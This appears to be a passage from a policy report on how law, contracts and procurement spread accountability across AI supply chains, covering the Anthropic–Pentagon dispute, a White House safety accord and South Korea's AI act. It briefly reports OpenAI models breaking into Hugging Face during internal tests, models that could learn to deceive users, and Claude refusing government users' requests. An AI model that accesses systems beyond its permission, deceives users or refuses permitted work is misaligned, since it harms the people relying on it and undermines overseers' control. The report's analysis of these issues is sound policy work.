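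This directive addresses the accountability horizon better than the other instruments here, because the patient can receive compensation before the firms settle how to split the blame. Claims against the hospital would normally fall under medical negligence law, since it used the product and did not make it. The directive covers death, injury and some losses of property and data, but not discrimination or lost earnings alone, so it would not help a rejected job applicant. It also exempts free, open-source software that its makers supply outside a business.

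### Critical suppliers to banks

If many banks rely on the same cloud or model provider, a failure there could stop them all at once. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models might also react to the market in the same way at the same moment. Financial regulators have therefore started to supervise some technology suppliers directly.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with failures and undergo an annual review. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to receive this status by the end of the year. The EU has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and in November 2025 European supervisors used it to name 19 critical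 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Both regimes are designed mainly to keep services running. A model could do a lot of damage by giving poor credit advice for a year without causing an outage.

Reed and colleagues also warn that foreign governments may object when a regulator supervises their companies, and that a supplier could face overlapping demands from many countries. They think these problems would be manageable in finance, where regulators already coordinate, but much harder for online content. They add that regulators may lack the expertise to spot risks across the whole system, and suggest that the law might make the major AI providers do that analysis. Microsoft, which funded their research, could be one of those providers.

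### Component lists

A component list, often called a "bill of materials", records a product's parts and their versions. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many software and connected products to keep a list that covers at least the top-level components. A fuller AI list for the triage assistant would name the model and its version, any adapter, the output filter, the guideline library and the hosting company.

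Suppose the developer discovered that one version of its model often missed heart attacks in women. An integrator with an accurate list of which version each hospital uses could warn the affected hospitals the same day. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend similar records for hiring systems, including who controls each part, what it depends on and when it last changed.

Such a list works less well for cloud services than for software a firm installs itself, because the supplier can change the service without telling its customers. Two hospitals with identical lists may also use different settings. In the hiring example, an auditor could start from a list of the parser and the ranking software, but the list would not show that their gaps multiplied.

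### Cloud companies as record-keepers

Cloud companies are another possible source of information, since most developers and integrators rent computing from them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews two proposals to give these companies regulatory duties. Egan and Heim want the US government to make computing providers check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. Heim and colleagues would also have providers keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required identity checks on customers who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill.

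Such checks are easier to apply to training than to everyday use. A company that trains a frontier model rents a lot of computing power for weeks or months, so the cloud provider knows it has an unusual customer. Finished models receive huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that customer checks let a provider see only one or two steps further along the supply chain. The provider might confirm an integrator's identity without learning that a hospital used the integrator's product.

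Some users would escape the checks by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people use finished models, and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But Ansari assumes that a cooperative company runs the model and that the user has low or medium ability. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own system.

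The privacy objection is strongest when the cloud company would have to read the requests, which its contract forbids in the triage example. Records of who sent requests and when are less intrusive, but they could still reveal a hospital's busiest nights or a start-up's fastest-growing product. *Accountability Capture* (2025) warns that records kept for accountability can also serve surveillance and corporate espionage. In its survey, 41% of responses reported recording information about users, and 29% about other organisations' employees. Its example is Amazon, which used other companies' sales data from its shopping site to find profitable markets and launch competing products. A cloud company that sells its own AI could use its customers' records in a similar way.

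A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Cloud companies could verify the customers who rent the most computing, keep records of how much they use, and disclose the content of requests only under a court order. Those records might help an investigator find someone who had secretly trained a dangerous model, but they would not show why the triage assistant told a woman with a heart attack to wait.

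## Contracts and public procurement as a way to govern AI

The hospital could have secured better records before it bought the assistant. A contract can entitle a buyer to the system prompt, the logs and a list of the guidelines in the library, so the buyer doesn't need a court order to get them after an accident. Contracts already set many of the working rules for AI, including some on matters that no legislature has dealt with. Governments are also large buyers, and some researchers want them to use their purchases to set rules that they have struggled to pass as laws.

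### Terms along the chain

Most developers publish a usage policy listing what customers must agree not to do with the model. The integrator accepts the policy and passes the relevant limits on to the hospital, usually adding terms of its own. In the triage example, those terms might require a nurse to confirm every suggestion and forbid the hospital from switching off the low-confidence warnings.

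Such terms do little if nobody notices a breach. The integrator can't tell that the warnings are off unless the software reports it or the contract lets someone check. Audit rights can also let the hospital or an outside expert inspect the integrator's tests and logs. A clause requiring notice of model changes is just as useful. If the developer retires the version that the hospital tested, 30 days' notice would give the hospital time to try the new one on old cases before any nurse relies on it.

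Suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $80,000 a year and owes an injured patient $2 million, this cap leaves the hospital to pay $1.92 million, even if the fault lay in the integrator's prompt. The patient never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit her own claim. Either side can usually end the contract after a serious breach, but the hospital would find that hard to do because it would have to run its emergency department without the assistant.

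### Standard terms for public buyers

Few public bodies have lawyers who can write such clauses from scratch. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission have drafted model clauses for them, last revised in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow audits and help the buyer explain decisions about individual people. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are voluntary and leave price and liability to the main contract. Their main attraction at the moment is that a city could use them to put many of the duties the EU has postponed into a contract.

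In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' AI purchases. They apply to contracts put out to tender from that October and exempt national security systems. Suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent, and contracts must protect the agency from becoming dependent on one supplier. A second memo, in December 2025, added contract terms under which language models should be truthful and ideologically neutral.

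Procurement can weaken safeguards as easily as it can add them, depending on what the buyer wants. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this effectively removes any limit a supplier sets beyond those already in law. Hegseth also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, which could cover safeguards built into the model as well as contract terms. By March, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a similar clause that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's policies.

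### The case for starting with purchases

In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) call procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. An agency can write new contract terms under its existing powers, without waiting for a legislature. A Colorado agency, for instance, could still require its suppliers to test for bias, although the state has dropped the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

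Buyers also have the most influence before they sign, because the supplier still wants the sale. They can then demand evidence that a regulator might need years to obtain. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on purchasing, tells officials to ask for results from real use rather than controlled benchmarks, and to confirm that a system works for the people who will use it. It also suggests asking who owns the data and whether the buyer can keep it after leaving the supplier.

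San José, California, has made this routine. The city's privacy office sorts each request by risk and approves the low-risk ones without further review. For the others, it assesses the likely effects and has the supplier fill in a fact sheet on the training data, the model's performance and how updates work. Security and privacy staff review the answers before testing and monitoring begin. The office doesn't have its own budget line, so other cities could probably afford something similar. The GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023, has members in 900 government agencies and does not let suppliers sit on its procurement committee.

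Kim and Kesari would make these fact sheets a condition of every award and renewal, on the principle of "no test, no renewal". An agency that has not yet paid can refuse to buy a tool without one. Kim and Kesari contrast this approach with New York City's hiring law, which relies on enforcement after employers have started using a tool.

### What state contracts contain

Most agencies have not used this opportunity. In research they describe as ongoing, Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah:

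| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and notice of breaches | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 91 |

The percentages alone are a poor measure of a contract's quality, because one strong audit clause could do more than ten weak ones. But the counts show that more than half of the contracts had no fairness or accountability provisions, since there were only about 91 such provisions across 215 contracts. The boilerplate category includes indemnification clauses, which determine who pays when a third party is harmed. For an AI system, these can matter as much as a promise to test for bias.

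A separate dataset of 621 state contracts, compiled for EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), suggests that weak terms last and spread. Kim and Kesari use it to calculate that the average contract ran for seven years. An agency that signed a contract of that length in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, would be bound by its terms until 2029. More than four-fifths of the contracts came through a shared purchasing programme, ValuePoint, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. This saves money and gives the states more bargaining power, but if the first state doesn't secure audit rights, dozens of others may go without them too. Good clauses would spread just as quickly, so the lead state's negotiators are an obvious place to start improving the terms.

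### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency hired Fast Enterprises to build MiDAS, a system that included algorithms to detect fraud in benefit claims. Over the next two years, the agency used it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud.

Published figures for the MiDAS case vary, and Kim and Kesari's article itself puts the number of people wrongly accused at both 34,000 and 40,000. These numbers seem to come from state reviews, which found that MiDAS made about 40,000 fraud findings with no human involvement and that about 85% of them, or 34,000, were wrong. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. The article also gives two prices for the contract, $47 million and $52 million. The lower price fits better with the article's total of $125 million for MiDAS and the system that replaced it.

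According to Kim and Kesari, neither the contract nor the $78 million, ten-year agreement with Deloitte for the replacement had meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits. Michigan also paid $20 million to settle a class action.

Better contract terms might well have stopped MiDAS early. Its error rate was 85%, so a hand check of 20 accusations would have found 17 wrong ones on average. The state could have done this check without the supplier's permission, because the claimants' files were its own. A clause would have helped mainly by making somebody do the check before the state paid. The trade-secret problem is harder to solve without a contract clause. An Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because, it said, the formula belonged to a supplier. Only a right to disclose, agreed at the start, would have ruled out that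 excuse.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Michigan asked too little of its supplier, whereas Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, was a supplier trying to set limits on the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.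 It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

When Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, he called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

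On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that, according to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the government had publicly used only once before. The next morning, the official whose memo justified the designation wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

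### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled mostly for the company. In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026).

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
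| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk, in the statute's words | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

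The courts disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. An American company that openly insists on its licence terms fits "any person" much more easily than "an adversary". But the courts also interpret the same events differently.

The Pentagon warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to the California court, the company gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see the military's prompts. Its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". The government largely abandoned its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism.

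The D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on the limits built into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The majority thought this gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that the model would work when needed. Both matters appear less serious in Lin's order. The refusals it describes happened when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. One executive had raised a question about the operation with a software supplier, and Amodei had then confirmed that Anthropic did not object.

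Unpredictability is a good reason not to buy a product, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Unpredictability is a weaker reason to single out one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, but that description also fits every other large language model the Pentagon might buy.

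Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives the better argument for the Pentagon. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if military operations depend on its product and it keeps control over lawful uses of that product. A commander cannot pause an operation to argue about a licence. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic suggested that officials could phone to ask for an exception, which shows why a fixed limit might be impractical in a crisis.

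The majority's reading of the law may apply well beyond AI. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that Congress was worried about deception and sabotage. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, and its members sell software under such restrictions.

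Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The appeals ruling stands until the court decides. It has harmed Anthropic, since the Pentagon cancelled the company's contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

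### The deal with OpenAI

Hours after Hegseth's announcement in February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it had negotiated in a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The terms OpenAI disclosed allow any lawful use and define the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by reference to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Tillipman considers this the main difference from what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic would have enforced its own limits, while under OpenAI's terms the Pentagon mostly decides what the limits mean.

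After protests from AI company employees and a boycott by users, Altman posted an amendment online stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman questions how much protection this offers, given the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks for everyone in contact with a foreign suspect and the answer includes a detailed profile of an American, whether that breaks the contract depends on how the Pentagon describes the task. Contract rules are also easy to change. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote theirs within days, and the public has seen only parts of the text, whereas a legislature would have had to debate and publish a new surveillance rule.

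If the government breaks such a term, a supplier can do little about it in time. Under ordinary federal contracts, the supplier usually has to keep working and claim money later. These deals may instead be "other transactions", a more flexible category that carries only the remedies the parties negotiated. Ending the contract cannot undo a use that has already happened, and the government might not let the supplier end it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, officials would use government powers to keep it until they had a replacement.

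OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, where it can keep its own filters and monitoring, which Tillipman thinks could stop a forbidden use as it happens. But the September ruling makes that protection legally risky. If being able to enforce its own limits can make a supplier a supply-chain risk, the supplier has to choose between promises it cannot enforce and safeguards that might get it excluded. The Pentagon tolerates OpenAI's safeguards for now, but a different secretary or a serious disagreement could change that.

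Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. Military users reach Claude partly through software from Palantir, a defence contractor, so Palantir's terms with the Pentagon may matter as much as Anthropic's own. A developer that refuses a use can't stop its competitors from allowing it. Altman told his staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

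### Who should have the final say

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the organisation deploying an AI system should have final authority over what the system does. Suppose a law firm's AI agent is about to send a file to an outside expert. The model's developer can't know whether the firm has approved the expert, whether the address is a personal account or whether the client has agreed. The firm can find out all of this. It will also have to answer to the client if something goes wrong, so a developer with the final say would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence".

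Wang proposes attaching a record to each important action an AI agent takes. The record would show whether the firm's rules allowed the action, what the agent assumed, who approved it and what happened afterwards. The firm would keep these records even if it changed models. An IBM survey found that two-thirds of technology chiefs already answer for AI systems they do not fully control. This suggests that the problem is common, though IBM sells products to solve it.

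The strongest objection is that a developer may see dangers that no customer can. A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts cannot know that the latest version has become much better at helping people make pathogens. Wang accepts this, and would let developers withhold a model or its most dangerous tools. Another objection is that many deployers are careless or understaffed, so local control would produce uneven results. Wang answers that developers can set a minimum standard for everyone, but no general rule can establish whether a particular bank transfer has the right approval.

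This division of authority works better for the law firm than for the Pentagon. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, which it had tested and might understand better than its customer. Its objection to surveillance was mostly about what the law should allow. Neither a software company nor the Pentagon has special authority on that, and Tillipman would leave such questions to Congress and the courts. Wang trusts deployers mainly because they bear the consequences, but that reason is also weaker when the worst consequences fall on someone else. The hospital may lose a lawsuit over the triage error, but the woman with the heart attack had no part in the contracts that determined how the assistant worked.

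## Regulating the developer as a company, or combining several approaches

Entity-based regulation applies to the company that trains the models. A feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI, triggers the rules, whichever model it is working on. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Most of the laws described so far depend instead on a particular model or use, and a contract binds only the parties that sign it.

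Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A frontier developer keeps changing its products after release, and a faulty model might help train the next one or secure the company's own network.

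### Objections to model and use triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to using a stand-in for danger, but they consider training compute a poor one. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasoned before answering. It could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, even though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Counting the operations is also getting harder. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial data for it, and 10²⁵ on repeating part of the run after a crash. The model falls below a 10²⁶ threshold in a state that counts only the successful run, but a state that counts everything would get 1.15 × 10²⁶ and its law would apply.

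A trigger based on dangerous abilities has a different weakness. If a developer comes under the law only when it finds such an ability, it has a reason not to look. Legislators could require testing, but they would then need another trigger to decide which developers must test.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign spy might steal an unpublished training method, or executives might quietly abolish the committee that oversees safety. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a skilled agent that knows little about pathogens and a weaker model trained on secret data about them.

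Rules for uses have two problems. The harder one to answer is that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably can't detect this and may be its first victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such rules cover too much. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Their example is a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted small businesses, so it fits only a larger employer. The example is also more an argument against one loose definition than against use rules in general.

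### A spending threshold and its duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research has to aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. This excludes narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces, which they leave to other law. They note that identity fraud and sexual images of children are already illegal, and accept that some uses of AI may need new laws. By their count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

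The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They also discuss hybrids, such as a law that applies to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but covers all of the company's activities. California's SB 53, which adds a revenue test for its main duties, is fairly close to this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose which duties companies should have, partly because they may disagree with each other. Light regulation would make companies disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they find. Stricter regulation might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest example they mention is the regulation of nuclear power plants, which need operating licences and face continuous inspection.

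Regulating the developer as a company can make reporting simpler. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine their models. Under a company rule, the developer could report every three months on anything dangerous it had found in any model it was training, storing or running, and report major decisions between those dates. This avoids some arguments about definitions, but somebody still has to decide which decisions are major.

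### A small firm and a large one

If a firm of 30 people that spends $20 million a year trained an open-weight model on virology data until it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the $1 billion trigger would not cover the firm. A rule based on dangerous abilities would, provided that somebody tested the model for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, company rules would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. In a footnote, they also consider placing duties on any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. This would deal with much of the problem, but it would bring back the kind of model-based trigger they wanted to avoid.

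A spending trigger would cover a company that spends $2 billion a year on a general-purpose model that turns out to be mediocre and harmless. If the law required only regular reports, this mistake would cost little. Compliance costs of $5 million would be 0.25% of the company's spending, and officials would learn that a large developer had found nothing alarming. Nuclear-style inspections would waste much more money, as well as the time of inspectors whom the government needs elsewhere. A spending trigger therefore suits light duties best, and a strict law would also need some evidence about the models.

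A company's spending can also fall while its model remains dangerous. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion in 2026 and builds a dangerous model, then spends $400 million in each of the next two years. Under the sample wording, the law stops applying to the company in 2028, although the model is still on its servers. Legislators could fix this by keeping the duties in force for some years after spending drops.

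### The White House accord

The United States now has a voluntary company-level scheme. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact.

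The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. They also agreed to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside assessors would examine the companies, and an independent committee of each board would review reports on the controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

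Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the accord has no trigger. It applies to the companies that chose to sign, so it includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chip designer, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. SpaceX, xAI's owner, now appears on the list in its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines:

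| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Give a timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | January 2027 |

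The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would cover internal tests like those in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The accord carries no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told the companies in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". But the pledges are still voluntary. For now, lawsuits are a greater threat to a company than the accord. OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the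 company is liable even if its models acted autonomously.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and its text refers vaguely to later "laws or regulations". The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Shortly before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warned that treating voluntary commitments as permanent could lead to a decade of them without enforceable accountability. Much therefore depends on whether Congress acts, and the president still opposes federal legislation.

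### Open models, incumbents and paperwork

Company-based rules work best while a company keeps control of its model. If a covered developer publishes its weights, the law can require tests before release but has little control over the people who later modify the model. If volunteers in many countries train a model together, there may be no company to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan would presumably reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which volunteers rarely have. That is a good answer for a group starting from nothing, but a weaker one if the group starts from weights a rich company has already paid for.

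A company might also try to stay below the threshold by splitting itself up. Three subsidiaries could each spend $400 million without reaching it, though together they would spend $1.2 billion. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

Regulating developers as companies could help or harm competition. A high threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage over rules for models. But the regulated companies may gain influence over the rules. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. The accord fits this description, since its signatories will write their own minimum standards.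 If government buyers treated membership as proof of safety, a smaller developer might have to adopt standards that its largest competitors wrote. Publishing the standards and letting outsiders challenge them would reduce this risk.

The accord's deadlines also help explain the worry about paperwork. Each company has to hire an auditor a month before it needs standards for the controls the auditor will check. Without agreed standards, a company could choose an easy test, pass it and publish the certificate.

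Some auditors share this concern. Desai (2026), the chief executive of an assessment firm, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a "giant loophole". In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor calls for rules that would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors' firms could profit from stricter requirements, but accounting offers some support for their argument. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A similar body for AI could set qualifications and check a sample of audits, though it would need people who understand the models.

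### Why one trigger is not enough

Each trigger misses cases that another would catch:

| Case | Dangerous ability | Company spending | Use in emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm builds a model that helps novices make pathogens | Catches it, if someone tests the model | Misses it | Misses it |
| A spy steals a large developer's unpublished training method | Misses it | Catches the developer | Misses it |
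| A hospital switches off its triage assistant's warnings | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

This is the simplest argument for combining approaches. It does not settle how closely to connect the resulting laws.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, would keep frontier laws separate from laws on deployed systems. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that frontier laws should deal only with exceptional dangers, while other laws cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data in deployed systems. The two sets of laws should refer to each other where that helps. Maldonado fears that "frontier" will otherwise become a label for every capable model. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado therefore wants Congress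 to direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

Separate laws let each regulator work in its area of expertise. Someone who can judge whether a model would help make a virus may know little about tenant screening. Separation also makes it easier to change one law without reopening the other.

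The opposing view is that duties should connect the organisations in a supply chain, because harm often comes from how their decisions interact. Reed and colleagues propose such duties for banking, and the earlier hiring case is a reason not to rely on checking each supplier separately.

In the triage case, under separate laws, the developer might report dangerous abilities to one agency while the hospital reported a patient's death to another. Neither report would have to reach the integrator, even though the integrator could correct the system prompt. If the duties were joined, the hospital would have to tell the integrator about the death, and the integrator would have to tell the developer if the model seemed to be at fault. The developer would also pass information about known faults to the integrator, which would pass it to the hospital.

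Joining every duty would be expensive, and small integrators would spend a lot of time passing on reports that nobody needed. But a legislature could keep Maldonado's separate triggers and still require this exchange of information after serious accidents, which would give cross-references between the laws some practical effect.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses both kinds of trigger. One set of duties applies to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet other conditions on technology and risk. The companies responsible must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The act applies the compute threshold to systems, although training compute is a property of the model.

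The other set covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, health care, hiring, lending and transport. Providers must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, prepare to explain its results and keep records. The triage assistant might well fall into this group, though the ministry also considers whether a person makes the final decision. Another rule applies at the company level and requires foreign firms above a certain size to appoint a representative in Korea if they have no office there. One of the size tests is annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million).

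The act is lenient by European standards. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

Its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Official guidance generally treats an organisation that uses a finished product in its own work as a "user", which does not have these duties. A Korean hospital could therefore switch off the assistant's warnings without breaking this part of the act, although medical law might still apply. Adding a second trigger did not change this, because both triggers place duties on the companies that supply AI.

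### What a combination has to specify

A law that merely combines a compute threshold, a spending threshold and a list of uses may give companies more forms to fill in without making anyone safer. It also has to match each trigger with a suitable duty. The law could require companies that spend heavily to report what they find, and firms of any size to have strong security and safeguards if their model has a dangerous ability. It could require hospitals that use a model in emergency care to keep the warnings on and have a clinician check each suggestion. The small firm with the pathogen model would then need strong security and safeguards, while the large firm with the harmless model would only have to report.

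The law also has to settle conflicts between its parts. For example, the developer might block detailed questions about poisons to prevent misuse, while the rules for emergency care require the assistant to answer them so that doctors can treat poisoned patients. The integrator might then break one rule by following the other. A combined law could let verified hospitals use a version without that block and specify which regulator approves it.

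Regulators should also be able to share a single incident report, so that a hospital does not have to describe the same death to several agencies in different formats. Each part of the law also needs limits. An acne app that runs on a small, harmless model should be exempt from the frontier rules, and a frontier developer should not have to write an impact assessment for every clinic its customers serve.

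## How much of a deployed system's capability comes from the model

Rules that rely on testing a model before release depend on the tests predicting what people will later be able to do with it. A developer can run the tests once, and a regulator can check them, if the model largely determines what a system can do. But if integrators and users can add a lot of ability afterwards, a model that passes could be part of a dangerous system a few months later.

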